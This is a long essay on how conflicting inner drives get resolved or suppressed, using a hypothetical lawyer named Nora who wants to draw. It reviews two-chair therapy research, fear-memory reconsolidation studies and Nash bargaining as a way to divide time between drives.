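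Noticing a contradiction between two views may not be enough to resolve it. Sotala takes an example from a book on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a patient called Walter judged himself harshly. When asked, Walter agreed that he wouldn't say such things to a friend in the same position, but this didn't help him. He improved after a role-play in which he had to argue a depressed friend out of the same judgments. Sotala thinks the question only pointed out the contradiction, while the role-play made Walter adopt the kinder view fully enough for it to change the harsh one. The harsh view could have prevailed instead if Walter had found a good reason why his own case was different.

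Sometimes both sides have valid concerns, as when a person wants to take social risks but also wants to play it safe. In such cases, Sotala recommends several rounds of dialogue, until neither side objects. Internal Family Systems therapy, which treats the mind as a family of parts, is one method of this kind.

A person may also find a description of the situation that suits both sides. Sotala describes a $50 parking ticket that will cost another $90 if the driver doesn't pay within 30 days. She wants to avoid the penalty, but she doesn't want to think about the ticket. An instructor he cites suggests imagining the ticket as a $90 cheque that expires in 30 days, so that dealing with it feels pleasant. The instructor insists that such a picture must be accurate, and this one is, because paying on time leaves her $90 better off than paying late.

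Money works as a common measure here because everything either side wanted can be valued in money. It would be a poor measure for comparing Nora's career with her drawing.

Sotala uses "integration" broadly enough to include cases where a person compares two beliefs and rejects one entirely. One side may also prevail just by being stronger. He discusses someone who prefers a sure thing when told it will save 400 lives, but prefers a gamble when told the sure thing will lose 100. Once she realises that these are the same choice, both thoughts are equally vivid to her. She may then work out the expected number of lives saved, or just follow whichever priority is stronger. Her choices become consistent either way, but in the second case the weaker priority no longer affects them.

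### When the truth leaves a drive unprotected

People sometimes resist examining a belief because one of their drives depends on it. Sotala imagines someone who believes she has a good reason not to abandon a friend. The part of her that values the friend doesn't want her to re-examine this reason. She might reassure herself that learning the truth would let her drop the friend but wouldn't force her to.

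Sotala admits this reassurance may be false. If her other motives for dropping the friend are strong, and only this belief keeps her from acting on them, then correcting the belief will end the friendship. He says she may need to do more inner work first, but he doesn't say what would protect the friendship afterwards.

Nora could lose her drawing class in the same way. Suppose she believes the studio gives away the place of anyone who misses two Thursdays. She mentions this rule whenever a client wants a late meeting, and it has kept her evenings free. Then she finds out there is no such rule. She likes drawing as much as before, but by spring she has stopped going.

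She has only corrected a mistake, and nobody has deceived her. But she learned about the studio's rules, not about why she wanted to draw, so her drives are no more reconciled than before. The version with her grandfather's letters is different because there the wish itself was based on the mistaken belief.

It may therefore be reasonable to refuse some kinds of knowledge. Sotala points out that most people would decline to find out how pleasant heroin feels. Trying it would make their expectations more accurate, but they fear it would also change what they want. But Nora could use the same argument to justify protecting her career by refusing to try even one drawing class, in case she enjoyed it.

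### Control that cuts off information

*Why Control Creates Conflict, and When to Open Instead*, an essay posted in April 2026, describes how a conflict may unfold when the two sides don't communicate. If two agents want to set the same thing at different levels, each has a reason to weaken the other. Anything one communicates might be an attack, so the other stops listening, much as two hackers attacking each other's computers would both use firewalls. Neither can then learn why the other wants something different or find an arrangement that would suit both, and the struggle ends when one subjugates the other.

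The author applies this to households, American politics and single minds. For example, when someone who is upset tells herself that she can't be upset now because her work is important, the feeling gets stronger. The author recommends "opening" instead, which means getting curious about what the upset part of her wants, and treats resistance as a sign that she has overlooked something.

The essay quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system that optimises for only some of the variables that matter will often push the others to extreme values. If Nora planned every week purely for her career, nothing in the plan would stop her drawing hours from falling to zero.

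The author is fairly confident of this but doesn't try to prove it, and asks readers to check it against their own experience. The experiments on suppression support only part of it. Mamat and Anderson's participants blocked their fears for three days without a rebound, so control doesn't always escalate a conflict. The point about lost information is more convincing. If Nora never lets herself think about drawing, she can't find out whether she misses the drawing itself, the company, or just an evening away from tax.

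Opening is also risky, and the author advises it only for people who can cope with disruptive information or who trust the other side not to exploit them. One commenter objected that someone who meets bullies every day is better off avoiding them than listening to them. Likewise, a man who has stopped drinking may not want to hear the case for a drink every evening. Nora's wish to draw poses no such danger, so she has less excuse for ignoring it.

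### Two chairs

Therapists have studied one form of inner dialogue for more than forty years. The client sits in one chair and speaks as her critical side, then moves to a second chair and answers as the side being criticised. The method comes from Gestalt therapy and is now one of the main techniques in emotion-focused therapy.

The psychologist Leslie Greenberg proposed that a conflict is resolved when the critic states its criticism, the other side expresses what it feels and wants, and the critic then softens, becoming friendlier towards the other side. Nora might begin by telling herself that drawing is childish, then move to the other chair and say how much she misses it. She might then return to the first chair and, if the critic has softened, admit that she is mostly afraid of losing her standing at the firm.

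The softening matters because it is a change in the dominant side, whereas devaluing a rejected option changes only the losing side.

*Resolving decisional conflict by Gestalt two-chair dialogue* (Greenberg and Webster, 1982) reports on a study of 31 people aged 17 to 65 who were torn over a decision. Webster's thesis from the previous year, *The resolution of decisional conflict*, gives more detail. The clients had up to six weekly sessions. The researchers rated their tone of voice, how deeply they seemed to be experiencing what they described, and how each side treated the other. They classed 13 of the 31 clients as resolvers because these clients showed all three of Greenberg's components.

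The resolvers were less undecided than the others at the end of therapy and a month later, when they were also less anxious. They reported more improvement in the problems that had brought them to therapy, and more change in their behaviour. *Essential process components of conflict split resolution*, a 1982 thesis from the same university, compares nine dialogues that resolved a conflict with nine that didn't. All the clients who resolved their conflicts had softened, and all considered the softening their most significant moment of change.

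These comparisons can't show that softening caused the improvement, because researchers can't randomly assign people to soften. The resolvers may have had milder conflicts or been about to improve anyway. Webster's clients had also attended a group session beforehand that taught them to see their conflict as one between two parts of themselves. They may have learned what a successful dialogue was supposed to look like.

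Clarke and Greenberg (1986), in *Differential effects of the Gestalt two-chair intervention and problem solving*, ran a better test of the method. They randomly assigned 48 people to two sessions of two-chair dialogue, two sessions of problem-solving or a waiting list. Two-chair dialogue reduced indecision more than problem-solving or waiting did.

This is good evidence that the dialogue helps people make up their minds, but they can do that without reconciling the conflicting parts, as Holyoak and Simon's students did in the libel case. Nora would be less undecided whether her critic had softened or drawing had started to seem worthless to her.

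### Relief without a gentler critic

Later researchers studied harsh self-criticism instead of decisions. Stiegler, Molde and Schanche (2017), in *Does an emotion-focused two-chair dialogue add to the therapeutic effect*, tested whether the dialogue adds to the benefit of having a sympathetic therapist. Their 21 clients had depression or anxiety and were very self-critical. For the first five, seven or nine sessions, the therapists only listened, empathised and built trust. They then added two-chair dialogue for five sessions. Because clients started the dialogues at different times, an improvement that began with the dialogues is less likely to be a coincidence.

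Depression and anxiety fell more during the dialogue phase than before it. Self-criticism also fell over the whole treatment, but not significantly more once the dialogues began. This doesn't fit well with the theory that the dialogue works by changing how the critic treats the rest of the person. The clients may have felt better for some other reason, or the questionnaire may have missed a change in the critic. With only 21 clients, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

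Every client had the dialogues second, after weeks of getting to know the therapist, so the order may explain some of the benefit. Stiegler's doctoral thesis, *Processing emotions in emotion-focused therapy* (2018), reports that clients had more episodes of strong emotion during the dialogue phase. Clients described the dialogues as awkward, draining and painful, but also helpful. Some said they had realised what they were doing to themselves.

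An earlier pilot, which had no comparison group, gave more encouraging results. In *A Pilot Investigation of Emotion-Focused Two-Chair Dialogue Intervention for Self-Criticism*, Shahar, Carlin and colleagues treated nine self-critical clients, who became more self-compassionate and better at reassuring themselves.

*Effectiveness of Emotion-Focused Therapy for Self-Criticism* (Wang, Douris and Timulak, 2026) pooled eleven studies with 531 participants. In the seven randomised trials, treated participants ended up 0.73 standard deviations less self-critical than the comparison groups, a fairly large difference. But Wang and colleagues judged five of these trials to be at high risk of bias. The same five tested training programmes in self-compassion and self-protection rather than courses of therapy, and most of the programmes consisted of 14 daily exercises. There were also signs that studies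 with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Even a real fall in self-criticism might not show that the two sides have reconciled. In their description of the two-chair task, the dialogue can end either with compassion for the criticised side or with that side asserting itself in protective anger. If it ends in compassion, the two sides may have come to an understanding, but if it ends in anger, the critic may only have lost an argument. That may not be a bad thing if the critic was cruel, but it isn't the agreement that Greenberg's model describes.

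Voice Dialogue, another method that uses chairs, had a similar result. In the study *From a place of vulnerability*, people spoke as their inner critic from a separate chair. They gained insight into the critic's history and purpose but also felt more in control of it. Nora might also feel more in control of her wish to draw if she had found a better way to suppress it.

The dialogue doesn't seem to be uniquely effective either. *Chairwork in individual psychotherapy* (Pascual-Leone and Baher, 2023) combined studies of chairwork in various kinds of therapy. Clients' symptoms improved a good deal after a single session, but about as much as after other methods (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations). Treatments that used chairwork repeatedly did better than treatments without it, by 0.40 standard deviations.

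### When happy people seem selfish

Psychologists in Barcelona looked for inner conflicts without asking people whether they felt torn. They had each patient describe herself, her ideal self and people she knew, and rate them all on the qualities she had mentioned. One depressed patient wanted to be happy rather than suffering, and generous rather than selfish. But she saw happy people as selfish, so getting better would have threatened her idea of herself as generous.

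The group calls this a dilemma. The patient doesn't have to choose between happiness and generosity, because her trouble comes from seeing the two as opposed. If she met people who were both happy and generous, or thought harder about those she already knew, she might manage to be both. Nora could be in a similar position if the only artists she knows are unreliable and she is proud of being reliable.

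The therapists' manual, *Dilemma-focused intervention for unipolar depression*, includes a two-chair session near the end of treatment. The part that wants to change and the part that fears change each say what they feel and want, and the patient and therapist look for an agreement. Feixas, Paz and colleagues (2018), in *One-year follow-up of a randomized trial with a dilemma-focused intervention for depression*, tested the whole treatment on 128 depressed patients who had at least one such conflict. They offered all the patients seven group sessions of CBT, then randomly assigned them to eight individual sessions of either dilemma-focused therapy or more CBT.

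Patients who worked on their inner conflicts improved about as much as patients who mostly worked on changing their negative thoughts and behaviour. Average depression scores in both groups fell from about 37 to between 21 and 24 after treatment, and were much the same a year later. Relapses were also about equally common. Half of the treatment was identical for both groups, which would have made any difference harder to detect.

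Feixas and colleagues reported depression scores but not whether the patients had resolved their dilemmas, so the CBT patients may have resolved theirs too. According to the trial's protocol, *Efficacy of a dilemma-focused intervention for unipolar depression*, an earlier study followed 87 patients through various kinds of therapy. Those who started with dilemmas tended to have resolved them by the end, although their therapists hadn't worked on them. Dialogue may be one of many ways for people to stop seeing two goals as incompatible.

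### From a voice shut out to a voice used

The American psychologist William Stiles and his colleagues have tried to describe what happens to the excluded side over a course of therapy. In their assimilation model, a person is made up of "voices", traces of past experiences that can speak and act when something triggers them. Most voices fit together, but a problematic voice, such as the memory of a humiliating failure, stays disconnected because it threatens the others.

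*Fluctuation in the Assimilation of Problematic Experiences* (Basto, Stiles and colleagues, 2018) describes eight stages through which a client can come to terms with a problematic experience.

| Stage | How the client relates to the problem | Typical feelings |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Warded off | Is unaware of it | Perhaps little distress |
| 1. Unwanted thoughts | Prefers not to think about it | Strongly negative |
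| 2. Vague awareness | Acknowledges it but can't state it clearly | Acute pain or panic |
| 3. Problem statement | Can describe it as something to work on | Negative but manageable |
| 4. Understanding | Sees how it connects with the rest of her life | Mixed, with some curiosity |
| 5. Working through | Uses this understanding to tackle specific problems | Optimistic |
| 6. Solution | Solves a specific problem | Satisfied and proud |
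| 7. Mastery | Applies the solution to new situations automatically | Neutral |

A client may feel calm at either end of this scale, but in between she has to feel worse before she feels better. Nora's report that she feels settled would therefore fit stage 0 or stage 7. If she has completely shut out the wish to draw, a week of good reflection might leave her more upset than when she started.

The move from stage 3 to stage 4 depends on a meaning bridge, a phrase, image or story that means the same thing to both voices. Basto and colleagues say that both voices have to change. One client, Laura, was dominated by voices that demanded perfection in everything, and she hid her experiences of failure. By the end of therapy, she could accept failure as a normal part of life, with less shame about her failures and less rigid standards.

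*What Can the Assimilation Model Learn from the Identity Positions Interview* (Stiles, 2007) discusses Maria, who felt powerless over her father's illness. During a research interview, she began to accept that she couldn't control it, and she felt better. Stiles argues that she didn't reach this calm by caring less about her father, since she went on caring about him and could imagine good futures both with him and without him. Nora's friends would need similar evidence, such as whether she can still talk warmly about drawing after deciding to do less of it.

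Stiles also describes a man, Antonio, who fits the model less well. Antonio said that starting his career made him anxious, then avoided the subject and became more dismissive as the interviewer pressed him. Under the model, he would be at stage 1, where people usually have strong negative feelings, but he showed little sign of pain. He may have been avoiding it successfully, or losing his student life may not have troubled him much. Stiles wonders whether this was simply good adaptation. If it was, someone who expects hidden distress could easily misread it as avoidance.

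The model rests mainly on detailed studies of single clients. Basto and colleagues followed a 26-year-old woman they call Alice through 16 sessions of emotion-focused therapy for depression. Her dominant voice expressed a fear of rejection, and the problematic voice asserted her right to express herself and be accepted. Two raters scored 554 passages from her sessions on the scale. Her stage tended to rise during treatment, though with many setbacks, and her depression score fell from 29 to 1. A year later it was 5, still below the cut-off of 13 for significant depression.

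But the researchers chose Alice from the clients who had improved, so her case can't show how often therapy goes this way. The raters also knew the model and decided which voices to follow. A voice that never became a main theme of the sessions wouldn't have been rated.

### Obeying a motive and endorsing it

The dominant side can also prevail in different ways. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, a motive is introjected if a person has taken in a demand without accepting it and obeys it under pressure from herself, for instance to avoid guilt or shame. A motive is integrated if she endorses it and it fits with her other values. Nora might stay at her desk until eight because she would despise herself for leaving, or because she thinks the work is worth it.

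*Motivational Determinants of Integrating Positive and Negative Past Identities* (Weinstein, Deci and Ryan, 2011) reports five studies of how people regard their former selves. People who acted mostly from motives they endorsed were more accepting of both the good and the bad characteristics they had once had. Those who acted mostly under pressure accepted the good ones but distanced themselves from the bad ones. They didn't reject other people's bad characteristics in the same way, so they seem to have been protecting their view of themselves. People who accepted both sides of their past also reported more vitality and meaning.

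The Rat Man similarly disowned his hatred, and these studies suggest that people who disown parts of themselves also tend to govern themselves by pressure. But a person can accept an old characteristic without satisfying a present drive even partly. Nora, for example, could look back fondly on herself as a girl who drew and still never draw.

Pressure can also be effective. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes* (Howard, Bureau and colleagues, 2021) pooled research on students and found that introjected motives were associated with greater persistence, but also with signs of poorer well-being. So Nora's fear of being a failure might keep her working late for years.

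If Nora's commitment to law were introjected, we would have reason to suspect that she was suppressing something. We can infer less about drawing from an integrated commitment, because devaluing drawing would also make her career fit better with her other values.

### Drives that the questionnaires miss

In *Goal conflict and psychological well-being*, Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal (2017) pooled studies and found that people with more conflict between their goals tended to report lower well-being and more distress. If inner conflict makes people unhappy, ending it might seem good however they do it.

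Those studies can't show which causes which. Conflicting goals may wear people down, but depression may also leave people with too little energy for all their goals, so that pursuing one gets in the way of another. Researchers also commonly measure conflict by asking people to list their goals and rate how far each one interferes with the others, which can miss a goal that someone has suppressed. If Nora keeps her sketchbooks in a drawer, she might list making partner, seeing her niece and getting fit. She would get a low conflict score because drawing wouldn't be on the list. If she goes to a drawing class on Thursdays, she would list drawing as well as making partner and get a higher score.

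The therapy studies have a similar gap, because their measures don't show what happened to the side that lost. They mostly measured indecision, symptoms, mood and self-criticism, usually by asking the client. Clients and therapists usually knew which treatment was being used and hoped it would work. The Barcelona trial was more careful, because its assessors didn't know which treatment a patient had received, but its main measure was still a depression questionnaire.

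Researchers could find out without much difficulty whether the two sides were reconciled or one was suppressed. Before the first session, they could have each client write down what both sides want and what would count as getting some of it. A year later, someone who didn't know how the therapy had gone could check what the client had done and how she felt about the option she gave up. They could also ask what she did the last time she had an unexpected free evening. If Nora's critic softened in March and she hadn't drawn anything by the following March, they could ask her what she had learned about drawing during that year.

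## Whether an old emotional belief can be overwritten

Some therapists think the right kind of learning can remove one side of a conflict altogether. They believe that many unwanted drives rest on an old emotional belief, and that therapy can rewrite that belief in the memory that holds it, leaving nothing to suppress. This may be what happened to the Nora who read her grandfather's letters. But a belief can also stop affecting someone while the memory behind it survives, and experiments on fear show how hard it is to tell the two cases apart.

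### Extinction and reconsolidation

Psychologists mostly study this with fear, because they can create a small fear in an afternoon. They show a volunteer a coloured square and sometimes follow it with a mild electric shock. The volunteer soon sweats slightly when the square appears, and electrodes on the fingers can detect the sweat. If the experimenter then shows the square many times without a shock, the reaction fades. Psychologists call this extinction, and many think exposure therapy for phobias works the same way.

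The fear often comes back. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, reviewed 242 articles on fear that returns simply because time has passed. (A different Anderson studies memory suppression.) Fear can also return when the person sees the square in a different setting, which is called renewal, or after a few shocks without warning, which is called reinstatement. The usual explanation is that extinction adds a memory of safety, which competes with the memory of danger but doesn't always override it. If so, extinction is a kind of suppression, though it takes no deliberate effort.

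That explanation may be a little too simple. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* (2020) points out that fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction seems to weaken some of the brain connections that support the original memory.

Reconsolidation would change the old memory more directly. The brain takes time to stabilise a new memory and has to make new proteins to do so. According to the theory, recalling the memory later can make it unstable again for a few hours, until the brain restabilises it. Anything that interferes during those hours could alter the memory itself.

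The best-known evidence comes from rats. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, reminded rats of a learned fear. They then injected a drug that blocks protein production into the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear learning. The psychologist Merel Kindt writes in *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* (2018) that the rats were as afraid as ever four hours after the reminder, but showed much less fear after 24 hours. The drug had no effect when it was injected six hours after the reminder.

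The drug may not have erased the memory. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) describes animal experiments with similar drugs in which a second dose just before the test brought the fear back. Those animals still had the memory, but apparently could retrieve it only in the drugged state.

### Ecker's sequence

The therapist Bruce Ecker and two colleagues, Ticic and Hulley, built a model of therapy on this research. In *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, first published in 2012, they claim that new learning can erase an old emotional belief and "not just suppress" it. Ecker (2015) counts the old learning as erased only when every sign of it has disappeared, in feeling, thought, behaviour and the body, and the person needs no further effort to keep it away.

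The therapy goes roughly like this:

1. The client describes the problem and works out which emotional belief makes it seem necessary.
2. She and the therapist look for something she knows from experience that can't be true if the belief is true.
3. She recalls the old belief vividly enough for it to feel true.
4. She brings the contradictory experience to mind at the same time, so that both feel true.
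5. She repeats the pairing several times.
6. The therapist later checks whether the old triggers still produce the old reaction.

One client in the book, Richard, doubted himself at work and kept quiet in meetings. When the therapist asked him to imagine speaking with confidence, he found that he expected people to hate him for it. His father had been a domineering know-it-all, and Richard had taken any confidence in himself as a sign that he was turning into his father. Later, he kept a suggestion to himself at a meeting, then heard a colleague make it confidently, and nobody minded. The therapist had him replay this scene several times alongside his old expectation. When the therapist eventually asked about the old belief, Richard said it no longer troubled him and that it seemed a little strange that it ever had.

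If this account is accurate, Richard reconciled his drives. He could still want to be unlike his father, but he no longer had a reason to keep quiet, because he had learned that a person can be confident without being arrogant. The Barcelona patient who saw happy people as selfish might have benefited from a similar discovery.

But this is a therapist's account of one successful client. Someone whose fear had been extinguished rather than erased might say the same thing on a day when the fear hadn't returned. Richard would be a better example of erasure if he had later moved to a firm with a hostile boss and still spoken up. His surprise at his old belief isn't strong evidence either, since the students in Holyoak and Simon's study also misremembered what they used to think.

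Kaj Sotala, who summarised the book in 2019, noted that the method needs something that contradicts the belief, which some beliefs lack because they are correct. He added that the client may also believe that changing the first belief would cause harm, and would then have to deal with that second belief first. For example, if Richard had also believed that his self-doubt kept him from making careless mistakes, he might have needed to examine that belief before he could safely give up the doubt.

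A vivid contradiction may also fail to rewrite a memory. According to *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* (2026), a good deal of evidence suggests that when events differ greatly from what people expected, they tend to form a new memory and leave the old one unchanged. Richard could then have ended up with two competing beliefs about confidence, much as people do after extinction.

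### A reminder ten minutes before

Ten years after the rat experiment, *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (Schiller, Monfils and colleagues, 2010) reported that people could overwrite a fear without drugs. The researchers taught 65 people to fear a coloured square and extinguished the fear the next day. Twenty saw the square once, as a reminder, ten minutes before extinction began. Another 23 saw it six hours before, and 22 had no reminder. On the third day, fear returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group.

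The researchers retested 19 of the participants about a year later, after giving them four shocks without warning. Only eight of them had seen the reminder ten minutes before extinction, and those eight again showed no return of fear.

The result attracted much attention because therapists could easily add a reminder to exposure therapy. In 2016 a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven submitted a plan for a much larger replication to the journal *Cortex*, which agreed in advance to publish the outcome. Schiller's team had reported excluding six people, about 8 percent, but by the published criteria the Leuven group would have had to exclude about three-quarters of their first 35 participants.

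McIntosh and Chambers (2020) report in *The three R's of scientific integrity*, an editorial in the journal, that Schiller told them her team had actually left out around half of the people who enrolled, many on "a judgment call" after the first or second day. Her team later published a correction.

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) then completed the replication in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, using criteria as close as possible to those the original team had actually used. They recruited 246 people and analysed 124, half of whom saw the reminder ten minutes before extinction. The next table shows how much more people reacted to the square that had been paired with shocks than to a safe one, adjusted for how strongly they reacted to the shock itself.

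| When the researchers measured fear | Reminder before extinction | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| End of extinction | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Start of the next day | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| After extinction was repeated | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| After four shocks without warning | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The fear came back in both groups, and if anything slightly more in the people who had seen the reminder.

Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020), members of the Leuven group, also reanalysed Schiller's original data and found that the difference between her groups depended entirely on the judgment calls about whom to exclude. With any consistent exclusion rule, fear returned to much the same degree in both groups. McIntosh and Chambers concluded that researchers should no longer count the 2010 study as evidence for the effect.

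Other experiments have had mixed results. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues count *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* (2012), which used unpleasant sounds instead of shocks, as a success. But *Are fear memories erasable?* (2012) reports two experiments in which fear returned despite the reminder. A meta-analysis from 2016 found a small to moderate benefit in people, but smaller studies tended to show larger effects, a common sign that the true effect is weaker. Ten years later, Anderson and colleagues reported that only a minority of studies had replicated the effect.

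That 2016 analysis also found that, in animals, a reminder did much more to stop memories of reward from returning than memories of fear. The reward result might be more relevant to Nora, since she wants to draw and isn't afraid of it. But there were too few experiments with people to tell whether the same is true of them.

The failed replication doesn't directly refute Ecker. He had already argued in *Clinical translation of memory reconsolidation research* (2018) that the reminder procedure would be of limited use to therapists. In his own method, people feel a contradiction rather than look at squares as they did in the experiment. Still, he can no longer rely on one of the most prominent experiments suggesting that experience alone can rewrite an emotional memory in humans.

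### Propranolol and the tarantula

Kindt's group in Amsterdam tried to interfere with reconsolidation by giving people propranolol, a drug that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline. *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* (2016) describes their first experiment with healthy volunteers, in which the drug reduced a learned fear the next day and prevented its return.

In these experiments, people who had taken the drug no longer startled as much when they saw the feared picture, but they still expected a shock. The fearful reaction weakened while the belief behind it stayed the same. In Ecker's model, by contrast, the reaction is supposed to disappear *because* the belief has changed.

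Kindt and her colleague Marieke Soeter then tested the drug on people who were already afraid of spiders. According to *Propranolol versus Other Selected Drugs*, participants who met a live tarantula and then took propranolol could touch or hold spiders for at least a year afterward. People who took a placebo after meeting the tarantula, or took propranolol without meeting it, didn't improve. A 2018 meta-analysis, *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies*, estimated the average benefit of such drugs for phobias and trauma at 0.71 standard deviations, but that figure depended heavily on the spider experiment.

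Later results from the same group were much less impressive. *Placebo and Non-specific Effects in Reconsolidation-Based Treatment for Arachnophobia* (Elsey and Kindt, 2021) found no benefit over a placebo in a trial with 36 people, and the placebo group did slightly better. *Over the Edge* (2022) reports that people's fear of spiders fell considerably and stayed lower for a year, but everyone in that experiment took propranolol, so the drug may not have been the cause. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) couldn't reproduce one of the group's earlier findings with learned fears. An earlier experiment, *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (2017), had also found no effect.

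The most informative trial is probably the one in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025), which treated 69 people with a diagnosed spider phobia. Each participant stood at an open terrarium with her hands on a glass box in front of it, while a researcher sprayed a tarantula with water to make it move. Immediately afterwards, 44 people took propranolol and 25 took a placebo. Half of the propranolol group and all of the placebo group returned two days later to see how close they could get to a spider. The other 22 from the propranolol group returned after four weeks.

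Two days after treatment, there was no convincing difference between propranolol and the placebo. Over the following year, the people who took propranolol and met spiders again after two days were more willing to approach a tarantula than the other two groups. Those who took propranolol but waited four weeks to meet spiders again did no better than people on the placebo.

This weakens the case that the drug had rewritten the fear. If it had, meeting a spider a month later should have worked about as well as meeting one after two days. Peters and colleagues suggest that people also need to discover soon afterwards that they can cope, and revise their view of themselves, which is close to what ordinary exposure therapy tries to achieve. The difference between the groups could also have another cause, since the groups were small and propranolol did not detectably affect heart rate or blood pressure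 more than the placebo did.

Peters and colleagues also point out that no test can show whether a person's memory has become unstable after a reminder. When a treatment fails, researchers can say reconsolidation never began, and when it works, they can't rule out extinction or a placebo effect. Ecker has the same difficulty with a client like Richard.

Some researchers still hope to erase fear memories. *How Fear Memory is Updated* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of doing this through reconsolidation and extinction. Animal research gives some reason for hope, but nobody has shown that a therapist can reliably erase an emotional belief in a person. People can lose a fear for a year or more, though, which may be all they want from treatment.

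### Conflicts of belief and conflicts of want

Even a perfect method of rewriting false beliefs would resolve only the conflicts that depend on a false belief. A man who avoids dogs because he expects them to bite may lose his fear once he meets enough friendly ones. He gives up nothing he wanted, since he only wanted to avoid being bitten.

Nora's wish to draw would be similar if it rested entirely on her mistake about her grandfather. But she may have come to love drawing for its own sake. In that case, reading his letters would remove her sense of duty, but she would still want to draw. She could find out which is true by drawing for a few evenings after reading them.

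Now suppose she has made no mistake. She would enjoy drawing, she would enjoy being a partner, and the firm really does promote people who stay until eight. If she followed Ecker's sequence and brought both sides vividly to mind, she would feel two wants that she couldn't fully satisfy together. She wouldn't be holding two beliefs that can't both be true, so repeating the exercise would give her no reason to drop either want.

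Most conflicts probably contain some of each. Nora may believe that leaving at six on Thursdays would keep her from making partner, even though two of the current partners did much the same for years. If she found this out, the conflict would shrink and she could keep both wants. If the belief were true, she would still have to decide how much time to give each.

People learn what to want as well as what to expect, so perhaps therapy could rewrite wants too. Ecker and colleagues describe a client, Tómas, who longed for someone important in his life to understand him. He said a therapist's understanding couldn't count, because he was paying for it. A therapist might try to change his sense of whose understanding counts, and he might be happier for it. But he hadn't made a factual mistake about what he wanted, so the change wouldn't be a correction.

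The same method could presumably weaken either Nora's ambition or her wish to draw, and it includes no way to choose between them. She would probably ask the therapist to work on whichever want was causing trouble at work. A drug that weakened wants would raise the same problem, because it could work just as well on a want that wasn't based on a mistake.

If such a treatment completely removed Nora's wish to draw, the tests for suppression couldn't distinguish her from the Nora who dropped it for a good reason. Her friends would have to ask whether she had examined her ambition as closely as her wish to draw. She may believe that making partner would make her happy, and she could check that by asking someone who made partner five years ago.

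## Bargaining among drives and what the rules give the weaker ones

If neither of Nora's wants rests on a mistake, she has to decide how to divide her time between them. Whether both get some of it depends on the aggregation rule, and some respectable rules give the weaker one none. The common phrase "negotiating with oneself" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that each side gets something.

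### Adding and multiplying

Suppose Nora has ten free hours a week to divide between her career and drawing. Let *x* be her career's share, so drawing gets 1 − *x*. Her career matters somewhat more, so she gives it a weight of 0.6 and drawing a weight of 0.4. Economists use "utility" for a number that measures how well a party does. In the simplest case, each drive's utility is just its share of the time.

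One rule is to multiply each utility by its weight and choose the *x* that gives the largest sum. The sum is 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2*x*. It rises with every hour Nora moves to her career, so the best choice is *x* = 1, which leaves no time for drawing even though drawing has 40 percent of the weight.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the utilities instead. In the version with unequal weights, the weights become exponents, and Nora maximises *x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4. This product is zero if either drive gets nothing, so the best split leaves something for both. Moving a little time to her career raises the product's logarithm at a rate of 0.6/*x* and lowers it at a rate of 0.4/(1 − *x*). The best split is where these rates are equal, at *x* = 0.6, so drawing gets four hours.

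Maximizing the sum leaves more for the weaker drive if extra hours bring diminishing returns. The first hour of drawing probably does more for Nora than the tenth, and we can model this by making each utility the square root of the share. The sum is then 0.6√*x* + 0.4√(1 − *x*), which is largest when 0.3/√*x* equals 0.2/√(1 − *x*), at *x* = 9/13, or about 0.69. Maximizing the product still gives *x* = 0.6, because taking square roots halves both exponents and leaves their ratio unchanged.

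| Rule | Drawing's hours if utility equals share | Drawing's hours with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 3.1 |
| Weighted Nash product | 4 | 4 |

The sum also depends on the units. If Nora had scored drawing out of 2 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.6*x* + 0.8(1 − *x*), and she would have to give drawing all ten hours to maximize it. Doubling drawing's scores only multiplies the Nash product by a constant, so the best split stays the same. This is an advantage of the Nash product, since nobody knows how to compare the satisfaction of an hour practicing law with that of an hour drawing.

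Philosophers London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list conditions that only Nash's original rule meets all of. No change to the rule's outcome could help one party without hurting another. Parties in identical positions get equal treatment. The outcome also stays the same if someone changes the scale used to measure a party's utility or removes options that weren't chosen. Giving the parties unequal weights violates the equal-treatment condition.

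William James wanted the winning side to do the losers some justice but didn't say how much. Nash's rule gives one answer, which in this example is a share equal to the loser's weight. But Nora still has to choose the weights. If she chooses them after she has mostly decided, devaluation may already have cut drawing's weight from 0.4 to 0.1, and following the rule would then give drawing one hour instead of four.

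### What a drive could take without a deal

In the cases so far, both drives get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule multiplies each party's *gain* over its disagreement point, which is what it would get without an agreement.

This time the two drives have equal weights, and each drive's utility again equals its share. Suppose that without an agreement, her career can take half the time. Nora gets five hours of work done by keeping drawing out of her mind, and wastes the other five because she is too restless to work and too guilty to draw. Her career's disagreement point is 0.5 and drawing's is 0, so the rule maximises (*x* − 0.5)(1 − *x*). This is zero at *x* = 0.5 and at *x* = 1, and it peaks halfway between them, at 0.75. Her career gets the five hours it could have taken without an agreement, plus half of the rest. Drawing gets two and a half hours, even though the weights are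 equal.

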